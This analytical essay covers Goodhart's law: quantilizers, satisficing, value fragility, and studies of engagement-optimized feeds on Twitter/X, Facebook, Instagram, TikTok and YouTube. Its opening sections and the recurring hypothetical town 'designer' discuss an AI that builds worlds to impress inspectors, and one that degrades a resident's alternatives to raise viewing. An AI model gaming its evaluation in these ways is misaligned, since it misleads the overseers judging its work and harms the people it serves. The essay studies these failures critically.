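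Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, apply a similar idea to AI decisions in general. A quantilizer starts with a range of fairly safe options, such as the changes that human town planners tend to propose. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction, say the top 1 percent. No proposal can become more than 100 times as likely as it was among the planners. If one in a million of the planners' proposals would lead to disaster, the quantilizer picks a disastrous one at most once in 10,000 choices. A smaller top fraction makes the typical choice look better but weakens this guarantee. The guarantee also depends on where the options come from, since a designer that invents its own has no record of safe planning.

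Armstrong also suggests restricting the search to realistic choices. If people face 25 important yes-or-no decisions, there are 2²⁵ possible worlds, or about 33.6 million. That is too few for a marketing world to turn up by chance, and because the decisions matter, there is a good chance that at least one of the worlds is acceptable. Some of the decisions might be about which AIs to switch on, and Armstrong adds the crucial condition that none of those AIs can itself be trying to satisfy the inspection criteria.

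Even a designer that makes only a few decisions at a time soon ends up choosing among a huge number of possible worlds. The designer in the town makes one change a night and either keeps it or undoes it, so after a year it has arrived at one of 2³⁶⁵ (about 10¹¹⁰) possible towns. It has tried only a tiny fraction of them, but it has used each night's rating to move towards those that score well.

The argument from rarity has a serious weakness. Armstrong's figures are invented, which is fine for an illustration, but they also assume that the AI draws worlds at random. No computer could draw 10¹¹⁰ of them. A capable AI would instead work out what impresses the inspectors and build it, just as people write novels even though novels are extremely rare among random strings of letters.

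A related problem with satisficing is that somebody has to set the standard. Kwa and colleagues point out that their model of accepting anything above a threshold could describe a satisficing agent. A satisficer that demands too much would therefore do no better than chance when errors are heavy-tailed. In the example with an error chance of 1/x³, the best threshold is around 3, but the inspectors could only work that out if they already knew how their errors were distributed.

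Developers of language models often limit optimization by penalizing the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. This can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can stay as close as one likes to its original behaviour and still get an enormous average score without becoming any more useful. Such a model behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally does something that gets an absurdly high score. The town's nightly rating prevents this because it is capped at 10, but the cap also means that a very good day and the best day of someone's life can get the same rating.

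Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping people involved instead of choosing one measure permanently. In their model, a robot that leaves everything outside its goal unchanged does no harm, but nobody knows how to build one that can do this for a large and unknown list of things. The alternative is to update the goal regularly to cover whatever people currently care about most. For example, if the designer had used up the easy gains in pleasure, people would change the questionnaire to measure friendship. This guarantees improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. It also requires people to notice what is missing, which a siren world would prevent.

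### Would a lower standard give better worlds?

Several readers disputed Armstrong's claim that a less demanding search is safer. One argued that the world with the highest score is probably not the best world, but isn't necessarily a bad one either. If the score is people's best estimate of value, the top-scoring world should still be their best bet, and a random world that meets a lower standard should be worse on average. Another reader granted that nobody has the right goal, but was horrified by the idea of fixing a wrong one by pursuing it less effectively.

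The first objection is correct if the errors are normal and independent, but only half right if they are heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, the top-scoring world is still no worse than a random one on average, but worlds that meet a lower standard can be much better than either. Armstrong's main reply, however, was that making a world score well diverts effort from making it good. If people want apples and the score is the number of bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. The same problem appeared in the table of pleasure, friendship and achievement, where the highest score went with the lowest value. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether impressing the inspectors competes with looking after the inhabitants. It probably would in Ines's town, since residents who spend their evenings demonstrating happiness have less time for their friends.

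What a random world is like also matters. An average result is tolerable if the alternatives are towns that human planners might have proposed, but nearly all the alternatives contain nothing that anyone would value if they include every possible arrangement of matter.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for a stronger claim, that value is fragile. On this view, if a powerful AI gets even one part of human values wrong and optimizes for the rest, the future could be worthless. An AI that accounted for everything about happiness except that people get bored might give them the same perfect experience over and over. One that left out contact with reality might put everyone in experience machines.

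The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that the goal has to be exactly right, though he doesn't try to settle the question. The best formal argument he knows of for this claim is extremal Goodhart, but he says it is not "any kind of airtight argument" because somebody still has to explain when and why the score stops tracking value. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special ways of being slightly wrong. For example, removing boredom entirely is a bigger change than misjudging how much of it people can stand.

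More recent work gives the worry some support. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy in which an agent that optimizes over a large range of possible outcomes leads to catastrophe with high probability. As with the earlier models, the result depends on assumptions about how the agent's goal differs from what people want.

Carlsmith points out that people's values already differ. Some of his friends would be happy with experience machines, and many people care mainly about themselves and their families. If every small difference in values were disastrous under strong optimization, most people's ideal futures would be worthless to most other people. He thinks many people's ideal futures would be far better for others than that, though he doesn't claim to have shown it. The cellist in Ines's quartet doesn't share all her values. If she could still live happily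 in a town that an AI had perfected for him, a designer might also be able to get some of her values wrong without disaster.

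## The Twitter timeline: what people engage with and what they say they want

Nobody has built a world designer, but social media companies already run AI systems that choose what billions of people see. Most of these systems mainly optimize engagement. Researchers can show users what a system picked and ask whether they wanted it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with Twitter a few months before it became X, and reported the results in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025).

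### How the feed ranks posts

An engagement-based feed predicts how a user will react to each post it could show, then ranks the posts with the strongest predicted reactions highest. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of behaviour, including reposting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. Milli and colleagues describe this as optimizing revealed preferences, because the system treats a reaction to a post as a sign that the user wants to see it.

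Suppose a much simpler feed scores each post by adding the chance that Ines will like it to ten times the chance that she will reply. The cellist's photo of a rehearsal has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A stranger's post calling amateur quartets a waste of time has a 1 percent chance of a like and an 8 percent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.01 + 0.80 = 0.81. The stranger's post ranks first, and an angry reply from Ines would count as a success.

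Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) found in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* that Twitter's real feed cut the visibility of posts with no likes by about 88 percent in early 2023. They counted the likes weeks later, so some posts may have had none because the feed had hidden them.

### The audit

Earlier studies found that emotional posts get more engagement, but this doesn't show that an algorithm promotes them, since people may follow accounts that post them. To separate these explanations, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of posts for each of 806 users: the ten that the algorithm would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The second set shows roughly what users would see based only on whom they follow. The researchers also preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

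The participants were American adults from an online panel who used Twitter at least a few times a week. In February 2023 they installed a browser extension that collected the algorithm's posts while hiding them from view. They then saw the two sets mixed in random order and reported, for every post, which emotions the author expressed, which they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to be shown posts like it. For political posts, they also judged how partisan the post was, whether it expressed out-group animosity (hostility towards the opposing political side), and how it made them feel about each side.

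The effect sizes below come from the preprint of the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) and are in standard deviations (SD) of the ratings in the chronological feed.

| Rating | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 |
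| Happiness felt by the reader, all posts | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Stated value, all posts | +0.06 |
| Stated value, political posts | −0.18 |

If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, an average post in the engagement feed would be angrier than about 68 percent of posts in the chronological feed. The same calculation for how much participants said they valued the posts gives 52 percent for all posts and 43 percent for political posts. Participants therefore slightly preferred the engagement feed's posts overall but liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed.

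Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed. But when asked, people barely prefer that feed overall, and they disfavour it for political posts. If we take their answers as the true goal, optimizing for engagement looks like the weak form of Goodhart's law for posts in general and the strong, harmful form for political posts.

Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the engagement feed. The researchers had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three, since companies test their algorithms on whether users come back.

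The audit surveyed each person once, about only some twenty posts, so it can't show whether any of these feelings last. Participants also judged every post, but when people scroll, a few memorable posts may matter more than the rest. The panel was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users. In the panel, 53 percent were under 35, compared with 33 percent in a national survey. The language model GPT-4 gave broadly similar answers about the posts' tone and politics, so the main results don't seem to depend on participants misreading the posts.

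### A feed ranked by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked posts by what users said they wanted. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty posts 1 if the user wanted to see posts like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then took the top ten, breaking ties at random. Compared with the engagement feed, these posts were less partisan and less hostile, expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety, and made readers happier.

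But the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer posts from the other side. It became less hostile mainly because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference in how the two feeds changed readers' feelings about either side.

Stated preference is therefore also a flawed target. If the town's designer asked Ines which neighbours she would like to see more often, she might leave out everyone who criticizes her playing. If the designer followed her answers, it would give her an audience much like the simulated flatterers, except that everyone in it would be sincere.

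The participants gave quick verdicts on single posts, and nobody asked them what mixture of opinions they wanted. Such verdicts differ from a decision, made after long thought, that one is better off without insults from political opponents. Economists have also long objected to stated preferences because people may say what they think they ought to want and then do something else.

The simulation may make stated preference look worse than it is. Its pool of posts was small and about half of it came from the engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil posts from the other side. When the researchers broke ties by out-group animosity instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. Several platforms already mix survey answers into their rankings, though engagement still carries the most weight.

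### Two selves with one account

People may spend time on things they don't want because they act before they think. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a guest emptying a bowl of potato chips at a party. The host sees the empty bowl and refills it, although the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

In their model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to start a session, and its preferences count as what the user really wants. But whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one before the reflective self can stop. Four numbers describe a session:

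- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each costs the user W. This gives

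expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't start.

Ines's feuding neighbours fit this model well. Suppose a scene of the feud is worth 3 to her reflective self and the same time with her viola is worth 1. If q is 0.8, she wants to watch five scenes a night on average. The designer then tries cliffhangers, which raise p and change nothing else.

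| Chance that a scene hooks her (p) | Scenes per night | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A designer that counts scenes would see each increase in p up to 0.9 as an improvement. At 0.95 she would watch 24 scenes a night and be worse off by 9, so she gives up the feud altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the longest sessions occur exactly where the net benefit reaches zero, which in this example is at 15 scenes a night. The model could explain why some of the heaviest users of an app suddenly delete their accounts.

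Longer sessions can also mean that the user benefits more. Suppose Ines goes from five scenes a night to ten. The designer sees the same increase whether the stories have become richer or have only gained cliffhangers. If they have become richer, so that q is 0.9 and p is still 0, her net benefit has doubled to 20, but if they have only gained cliffhangers, so that p is 5/6 and q is still 0.8, it has halved to 5.

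The platform in this model tries to make its users happy, not to make money from them, but it harms them because it assumes that longer sessions mean happier users. This assumption works reasonably well if no content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable. A platform could test the assumption by asking users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and later falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to put down.

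Adding breaks may also help. In the row where p is 0.9, replacing one scene in ten with an empty street that is worth nothing and hooks nobody lowers the average p to 0.81 and the average v to 2.7. If q stays the same, Ines watches about 9 items a night instead of 14, and her net benefit rises from 1 to about 4.2. A designer that maximized viewing would reject this change.

The model, by definition, counts only what Ines wants on reflection. A hedonist might object that her enjoyment of the extra scenes while she watches them should also count. The model also assumes that her tastes stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a designer that changes what she wants.

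### The cost of steering an algorithm

Users can try to train a feed by ignoring what they don't want more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies how much foresight this takes. In its model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with each item, and their impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm uses information about how users tend to behave to offer whatever it predicts will keep them engaged longest.

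Suppose Ines watches the feud for 30 minutes whenever she starts it and a quartet recording for only 10, although she gets more from the recording. Offering the feud still gives the algorithm more viewing time unless she turns it down more than two thirds of the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better offers later.

Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. The others end up serving the algorithm's goal instead. Users may need to look a long way ahead, and steering the algorithm is harder when many other users really do prefer the feud. A signal that takes a little extra effort, such as a click with no benefit of its own, makes steering much easier because users can show what they dislike without refusing it so often.

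These results are theoretical and assume that users know their choices affect what they see next. In Yampolskiy's proposal, Ines may have forgotten that she is in a simulation. She would then have no reason to turn down an entertaining evening in order to teach the designer something.

### Experiments on real feeds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction and made them more likely to follow conservative activists, but it had no significant effect on their wellbeing.

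Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it did not produce the opposite changes. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. If so, the feed had a lasting influence on what people chose for themselves, which is close to preference influence. But people who pick a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and the political direction of the effect may be specific to X at that time.

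This finding also suggests that Milli and colleagues' audit could understate the algorithm's total influence. They used the chronological feed to represent people's own choices, but an algorithm may have helped make those choices.

Other experiments left the company's algorithm running and reordered its results with a browser extension. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; later version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied 1,256 X users during the 2024 American election campaign. They used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. After a week with these posts moved down the feed, users felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. They also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, though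 not in a survey afterwards. The researchers found no significant change in engagement, so ranking the hostile posts higher may not have benefited the company much either.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, six-month test on Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees. They reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but increased it by 19 seconds on X.

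Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 SD. Most of this effect came from two of the alternative feeds, one that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The news feed was also one of the two that clearly reduced hostility between the parties, but a company that judged it by user satisfaction might have dropped it. The effects were all small, and the researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers, though most people use social media on their phones.

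### How far the precedent carries

Platforms sell advertising, so they usually earn more when people stay longer. A designer without advertisers would have less reason to keep Ines watching the feud against her interests, so a designed world would be somewhat safer. The improvement may be modest, because the platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model puts its users' welfare first and can still leave them with no net benefit.

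Platforms are also weaker optimizers than a superintelligent designer would be. They mostly sort posts that people have already written. X doesn't seem to have found the order that keeps people there longest, since Stray and colleagues increased the time people spent on it while pursuing a different goal. A world designer could write every scene of the feud for Ines alone and try far more versions, so any flaw in its measure would be more dangerous. It might also learn much more about what she values, but that knowledge would also help it write better cliffhangers.

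A feed takes up only part of a day. Piccardi and colleagues asked their participants to use X daily, but half of them had the feed open for less than about 19 minutes a day. A designer whose world fills the whole day is safer in one respect. A platform benefits if Ines stays up watching instead of sleeping, and its figures don't show how tired she is the next morning. A world designer can see that morning too, and it can't increase the total time she spends in its world because she is always there.

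However, having a life outside the feed protects people. In the model, Ines stops watching once the feud makes her worse off. Experimenters can also pay people to leave a platform and see whether they feel better. Both depend on people having alternatives to the feed, and in a designed world the designer controls those alternatives too.

Suppose the designer makes the concert hall cold and the quartet quarrelsome, so that time with the viola is worth 0.2 to Ines instead of 1. Even with p at 0.95, the feud now gives her a net benefit of 10.2, and she watches 24 scenes a night. That is slightly more than the 10 she got at the start, when there were no cliffhangers and she watched five. But net benefit compares the feud with what else she could do, which is now much worse. In the time it takes to watch 24 scenes, she used to get 15 from the feud and 19 from the viola, or 34 in all. Now she gets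 only 15 from the feud. The designer could get there without planning to, by trying small changes and keeping the ones that increased viewing, and Ines would have no reason to stop watching.

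## Paying people to leave Facebook, Instagram and TikTok

If Ines never stops watching the feud and nobody leaves the town, the designer can cite this as proof that people like living there. This is an argument from revealed preference, which assumes that people who disliked their world would leave. A social media company could make the same argument about its users. Economists have tested it by paying people to leave social media and measuring how they feel afterwards, and by asking how much they would have to be paid to leave.

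### Does leaving make people happier?

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reported the first large experiment of this kind. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users $102 each to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Compared with users who kept their accounts, those who left spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news but were less politically polarized, and their wellbeing improved slightly. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

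*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment, which university researchers ran around the 2020 presidential election with Meta, which owns both platforms but could not block publication. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into an index of emotional state.

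| Experiment | People analysed | Payment | Time away | Average improvement (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,637 | $102 | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | $150 | 6 weeks | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | $150 | 6 weeks | 0.041 |

These gains are small. If emotional state follows a bell curve, six weeks without Facebook would move the median user to the 52.4th percentile, and six weeks without Instagram to the 51.6th. The average change is equivalent to 3.8 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, so leaving Facebook had about 22 percent of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15 percent.

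The Instagram result could also be due to chance, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. The effect may be larger for some people than the average suggests. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

Users who left Instagram gave up about 20 minutes a day on it and spent all of that time on other apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with its substitutes rather than with time offline. Users who left Facebook gave up 37 minutes a day and spent about three quarters of that time on other apps.

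The sample leaves out the people who were most attached to the platforms, since participants had to agree to leave for $25 a week. Fewer than 1 percent of the users Meta invited completed the experiment. The index covers only three feelings, so it doesn't show whether people approved of how they had spent their time. Each participant left while most of their friends stayed, which may be very different from everyone leaving together.

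### A product its users wish did not exist

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked at this difference in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked active users of TikTok or Instagram to put a price on three versions of a four-week deactivation:

1. The student leaves alone, and everyone else stays.
2. The student leaves after the researchers have asked all the other participating students at the university to leave for money.
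3. All participating students at the university leave, including the student.

The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if two thirds of the students at a university signed up. They also used a standard method that rewards honest answers by comparing the amount a student names with a randomly drawn offer. A student who names $50 leaves if the offer is higher and stays if it is lower, so exaggerating can only make her miss an offer she would have liked.

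The average TikTok user needed to be paid $55 to leave on their own and $39 to leave if the others were leaving, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave. The average Instagram user needed $47 to leave on their own and $37 if the others were leaving, but would have paid $6 for everyone to leave.

Economists usually treat the first price as the benefit people get from a product, which would make four weeks of TikTok worth $55. Ines, a hypothetical student whose prices match the TikTok averages, could need that much to leave alone and still want TikTok gone. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to her, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24, because she would pay $24 for everyone to be off it. Being the only one without it is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79, because she would need another $55 to leave alone. Being the only one still using it is worth $39, because she would need that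 much to leave after everyone else had.

| | Everyone else uses TikTok | Nobody else uses TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Ines uses it | −24 | 39 |
| Ines doesn't use it | −79 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, Ines is better off using TikTok. If all the students have the same preferences, they all use it, and each is $24 worse off than if nobody did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people can fall into such a trap even when they have self-control and accurate expectations.

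The table simplifies the results of *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), because the averages combine students who felt very differently and some users would have stayed even in the mass deactivation. About 60 percent of active TikTok users and 46 percent of active Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave. The most common reason they gave for still using the platform was fear of missing out. They also mentioned entertainment, information and addiction.

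The students might simply have disliked technology companies or seeing other people stare at their phones, so the researchers asked the same questions about navigation and map apps. Students also valued these apps less if everyone would lose them, but the value stayed large and positive. Some students may have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, since on average they gave the Instagram deactivation about a 45 percent chance. However, those who thought it more likely wanted it more, so these doubts probably made the trap look smaller than it is. The sample is a bigger concern, because only 57 percent of those who started the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who started the Instagram survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have been more willing than most to see the platforms go.

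A company can profit from such a trap by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green instead of blue, marking out people who don't own an iPhone. Suppose TikTok lowered the −79 in the table to −100 without changing anything for its users. Ines would then need $76 instead of $55 to leave TikTok on her own, and the product would be more valuable by the usual measure.

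### Habit and self-control

People may also stay because they find it hard to stop. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, paid people to cut their social media use for a limited time and found that they continued to use it less after the payments ended. This suggests that social media is habit-forming, meaning that using it today makes people want it more tomorrow. The researchers also let people limit their own future screen time, which substantially reduced use. People who expected to use their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have little reason to set binding limits, so this result suggests self-control problems. Participants seemed to pay little attention to how habits form and to be only partly aware of their self-control problems.

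Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and attribute 31 percent of social media use to self-control problems. The exact share depends on the model, but participants also reported that after cutting down, they were less likely to lose sleep or use their phones to procrastinate, according to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an account of the study by the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

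People don't necessarily endorse the other 69 percent. In the TikTok example, Ines has perfect self-control and still uses an app she wishes nobody had.

Habit also makes it harder to interpret a decision to stay. If Ines has gone to the bathhouse every evening for ten years, part of her desire to go tonight comes from those earlier visits, and she might never have chosen to acquire it. If she stopped yesterday, her craving today would be poor evidence that she was better off when she went.

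### Is the price people put on staying real?

A defender of the designer could reply that people who demand $55 to leave know what they are giving up, and may want other things more than a slightly better mood. The people who left Facebook in 2018 knew less about the news, and someone could reasonably accept a little more anxiety to stay informed or see photos of a nephew who lives abroad. The average emotional gains from leaving are so small that even modest benefits from staying could outweigh them.

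The 2018 experiment gives this reply some support. Before and after the deactivation, the researchers measured how much people would charge to give up Facebook. In an earlier version of the paper, Allcott, Braghieri and their co-authors concluded that any tendency to overvalue Facebook was "likely minor" compared with its large benefit. In the published abstract, they instead emphasize that deactivation lowered people's valuations, so the usual measures may overstate the benefit. Both conclusions can be true, because the valuations could fall and still be high.

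The prices therefore seem to measure something real, but it is narrower than what the designer needs to know. A student who won't leave TikTok for less than $55 would probably be worse off if she left while her friends stayed. But to know whether TikTok is good for her, one has to compare her life now with her life on a campus where nobody uses it, and most of the TikTok users in the study preferred the campus without it. The defender has a better case with Instagram, since 54 percent of its active users would not have paid to remove it, and a better one still with map apps, which people valued on both measures.

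### Leaving as a test of a designed world

Suppose the designer reports that none of the four thousand residents left the town last year. We can't conclude much from this unless we know what they would have lost by leaving. Ines might have to give up her house, her savings and several friends who can't come with her because they are simulated characters. A formal right to leave, like the "divorce" option in Yampolskiy's shared universes, doesn't prevent these losses. If she could take her money and her viola and come back whenever she liked, her decision to stay would be better evidence that she preferred the town. When leaving means losing this much, a departure is more informative than a decision to stay, because the person must have a strong reason to go.

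An independent body could measure the cost by offering residents various sums to live elsewhere for a few months. It would also need to know who would stay behind. Each member of Ines's quartet might demand a large payment to leave alone, although all four would gladly pay to leave together. The town would then be a trap for them, even though each is right to stay while the others do. The value of the outside world also depends on who else is there. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that people valued other social apps substantially more when a proposed ban would remove everyone from TikTok than when only one user would leave.

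The designer of a personal universe could create the same pressure with simulated friends who spend every evening at the bathhouse, even though the universe contains no other real people. If Ines has forgotten that she is in a simulation, she will feel as left out as she would with real friends.

Her opinion also counts for more if she has lived outside recently. Someone who has spent twenty years in the town can only guess what life elsewhere would be like. A short break may not be enough to find out. In the 2020 experiment, about 90 percent of the comparison group used the platform on a typical day both before and after their week away. But after four weeks away in 2018, people put a lower value on Facebook and used it much less. The outside also has to be different enough from the town. The people who left Instagram spent the time on other apps. Similarly, if Ines spent her months away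 in another town run by the same designer, she would only be comparing two of its products.

The best evidence for the town would be that residents chose to return after spending several months outside with the people they care about, when they could stay there or return without penalty. But the residents most attached to the town would be the least likely to volunteer for this test, just as the Facebook experiment excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week. The independent body could include them only by offering much larger payments or forcing them out of their homes, and forcing them out would be hard to justify if they were happy there.

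## Replacing engagement with a better measure: YouTube, Facebook and Sora

Neither long viewing times nor a decision to stay proves that people are well served, so a well-meaning company might look for a better measure. YouTube moved from clicks to viewing time and then to surveys. Facebook began counting conversations. OpenAI promised that most users of its video app, Sora, would look back after six months and feel that it had made their lives better.

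### From clicks to "valued watchtime"

YouTube's early recommendations rewarded videos that attracted clicks. A video with a misleading title could do well even if everyone who opened it left within seconds. In March 2012 the company began favouring videos that led people to spend more time watching, both on the video itself and on the ones after it. Views immediately fell by 20 percent, YouTube reports in *On YouTube's recommendation system*. But by May the average viewing time had reached four minutes, up from one minute the year before, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*.

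In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube argued that people who watch more must be happier with what they find, and added that longer viewing brings in more revenue. The assumption about happiness fails in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where cliffhangers lengthen a session and make it worse. Some video makers tried to game the new system by shortening their videos so that viewers would finish more of them, or by lengthening them to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that these tricks could backfire, because it counted what a video added to the whole session.

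Viewers can waste whole sessions too. The YouTube engineer who wrote the company's history admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Another YouTube employee, Beaupré, told PPC Land about viewers who sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes.

YouTube says it changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", according to Fortune (2019). It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and a measure it calls valued watchtime counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five.

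Even so, YouTube doesn't base its recommendations on satisfaction alone. Somebody may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company doesn't want to recommend it. Human evaluators judge whether videos are misleading or harmful, a model extends their judgements to the rest of the site, and the system demotes videos judged to be either. A world designer with a similar rule would withhold some things that satisfy Ines, and somebody else would have to decide which.

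### Predicting answers that nobody gave

Very few people answer surveys. Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe the system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5 percent of views, and people click on fewer than 2 percent of those questionnaires, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

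Companies use a model to predict the missing answers. They train it on the answers they do get, together with what they know about the viewer and the video, such as the video's topic, how long the person watched and whether they liked it. They then use the model to predict everyone else's answers and add these predictions to the ranking. YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training so that it can check the predictions against them.

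Suppose Ines has never answered a survey, but she watches concert recordings to the end and often shares them. Other people who did this gave the recordings five stars, so the model predicts five stars from her. If she finishes bad performances because she enjoys the mistakes, the feed will show her more bad performances and count each one as a success.

These predictions can be weak. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4 percent of the variation. If both follow bell curves, a video with a predicted rating 2 standard deviations above average will typically get an actual rating only 0.4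 standard deviations above average. This shortfall is an example of regressional Goodhart. Part of it may come from people answering erratically, which no model could predict.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how well a video matches the viewer's interests, partly from the main ranking system's predictions of what the viewer will do. To some extent, it therefore converts predicted engagement into predicted interest. If someone who loves a video and someone who just can't stop watching behave alike, the model needs other information to tell them apart. When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as a true interest, they were right 48.3 percent of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2 percent, but more than a third of the videos it identifies as true interests still don't match.

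Researchers also tend to check surveys against behaviour. Li and colleagues found that people who said they were satisfied with a video also behaved more positively towards it than usual, and took this as evidence that the questionnaire works. This does suggest that people answer sensibly. But researchers who use this check count a mismatch between answers and behaviour as a fault in the survey, even though surveys are most useful when the two differ.

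*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) goes further and uses engagement as its measure of satisfaction. Its "user satisfaction metrics" are return visits, time in the app, viewing time, number of videos watched, and actions such as likes and comments. The researchers adjusted two ranking systems, including Li and colleagues' survey-trained system, and found that all of these measures rose over seven days. They concluded that the adjustment brought the systems closer to true satisfaction. But these metrics would also count Ines as highly satisfied because the feud keeps her up for three hours a night.

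### Facebook counts conversations

In January 2018 Facebook tried to replace passive viewing with contact between people. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the News Feed would favour posts that start conversations, particularly among friends and family. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for wellbeing than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to get more out of it.

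Facebook also had a less public reason. According to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), likes, comments and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave.

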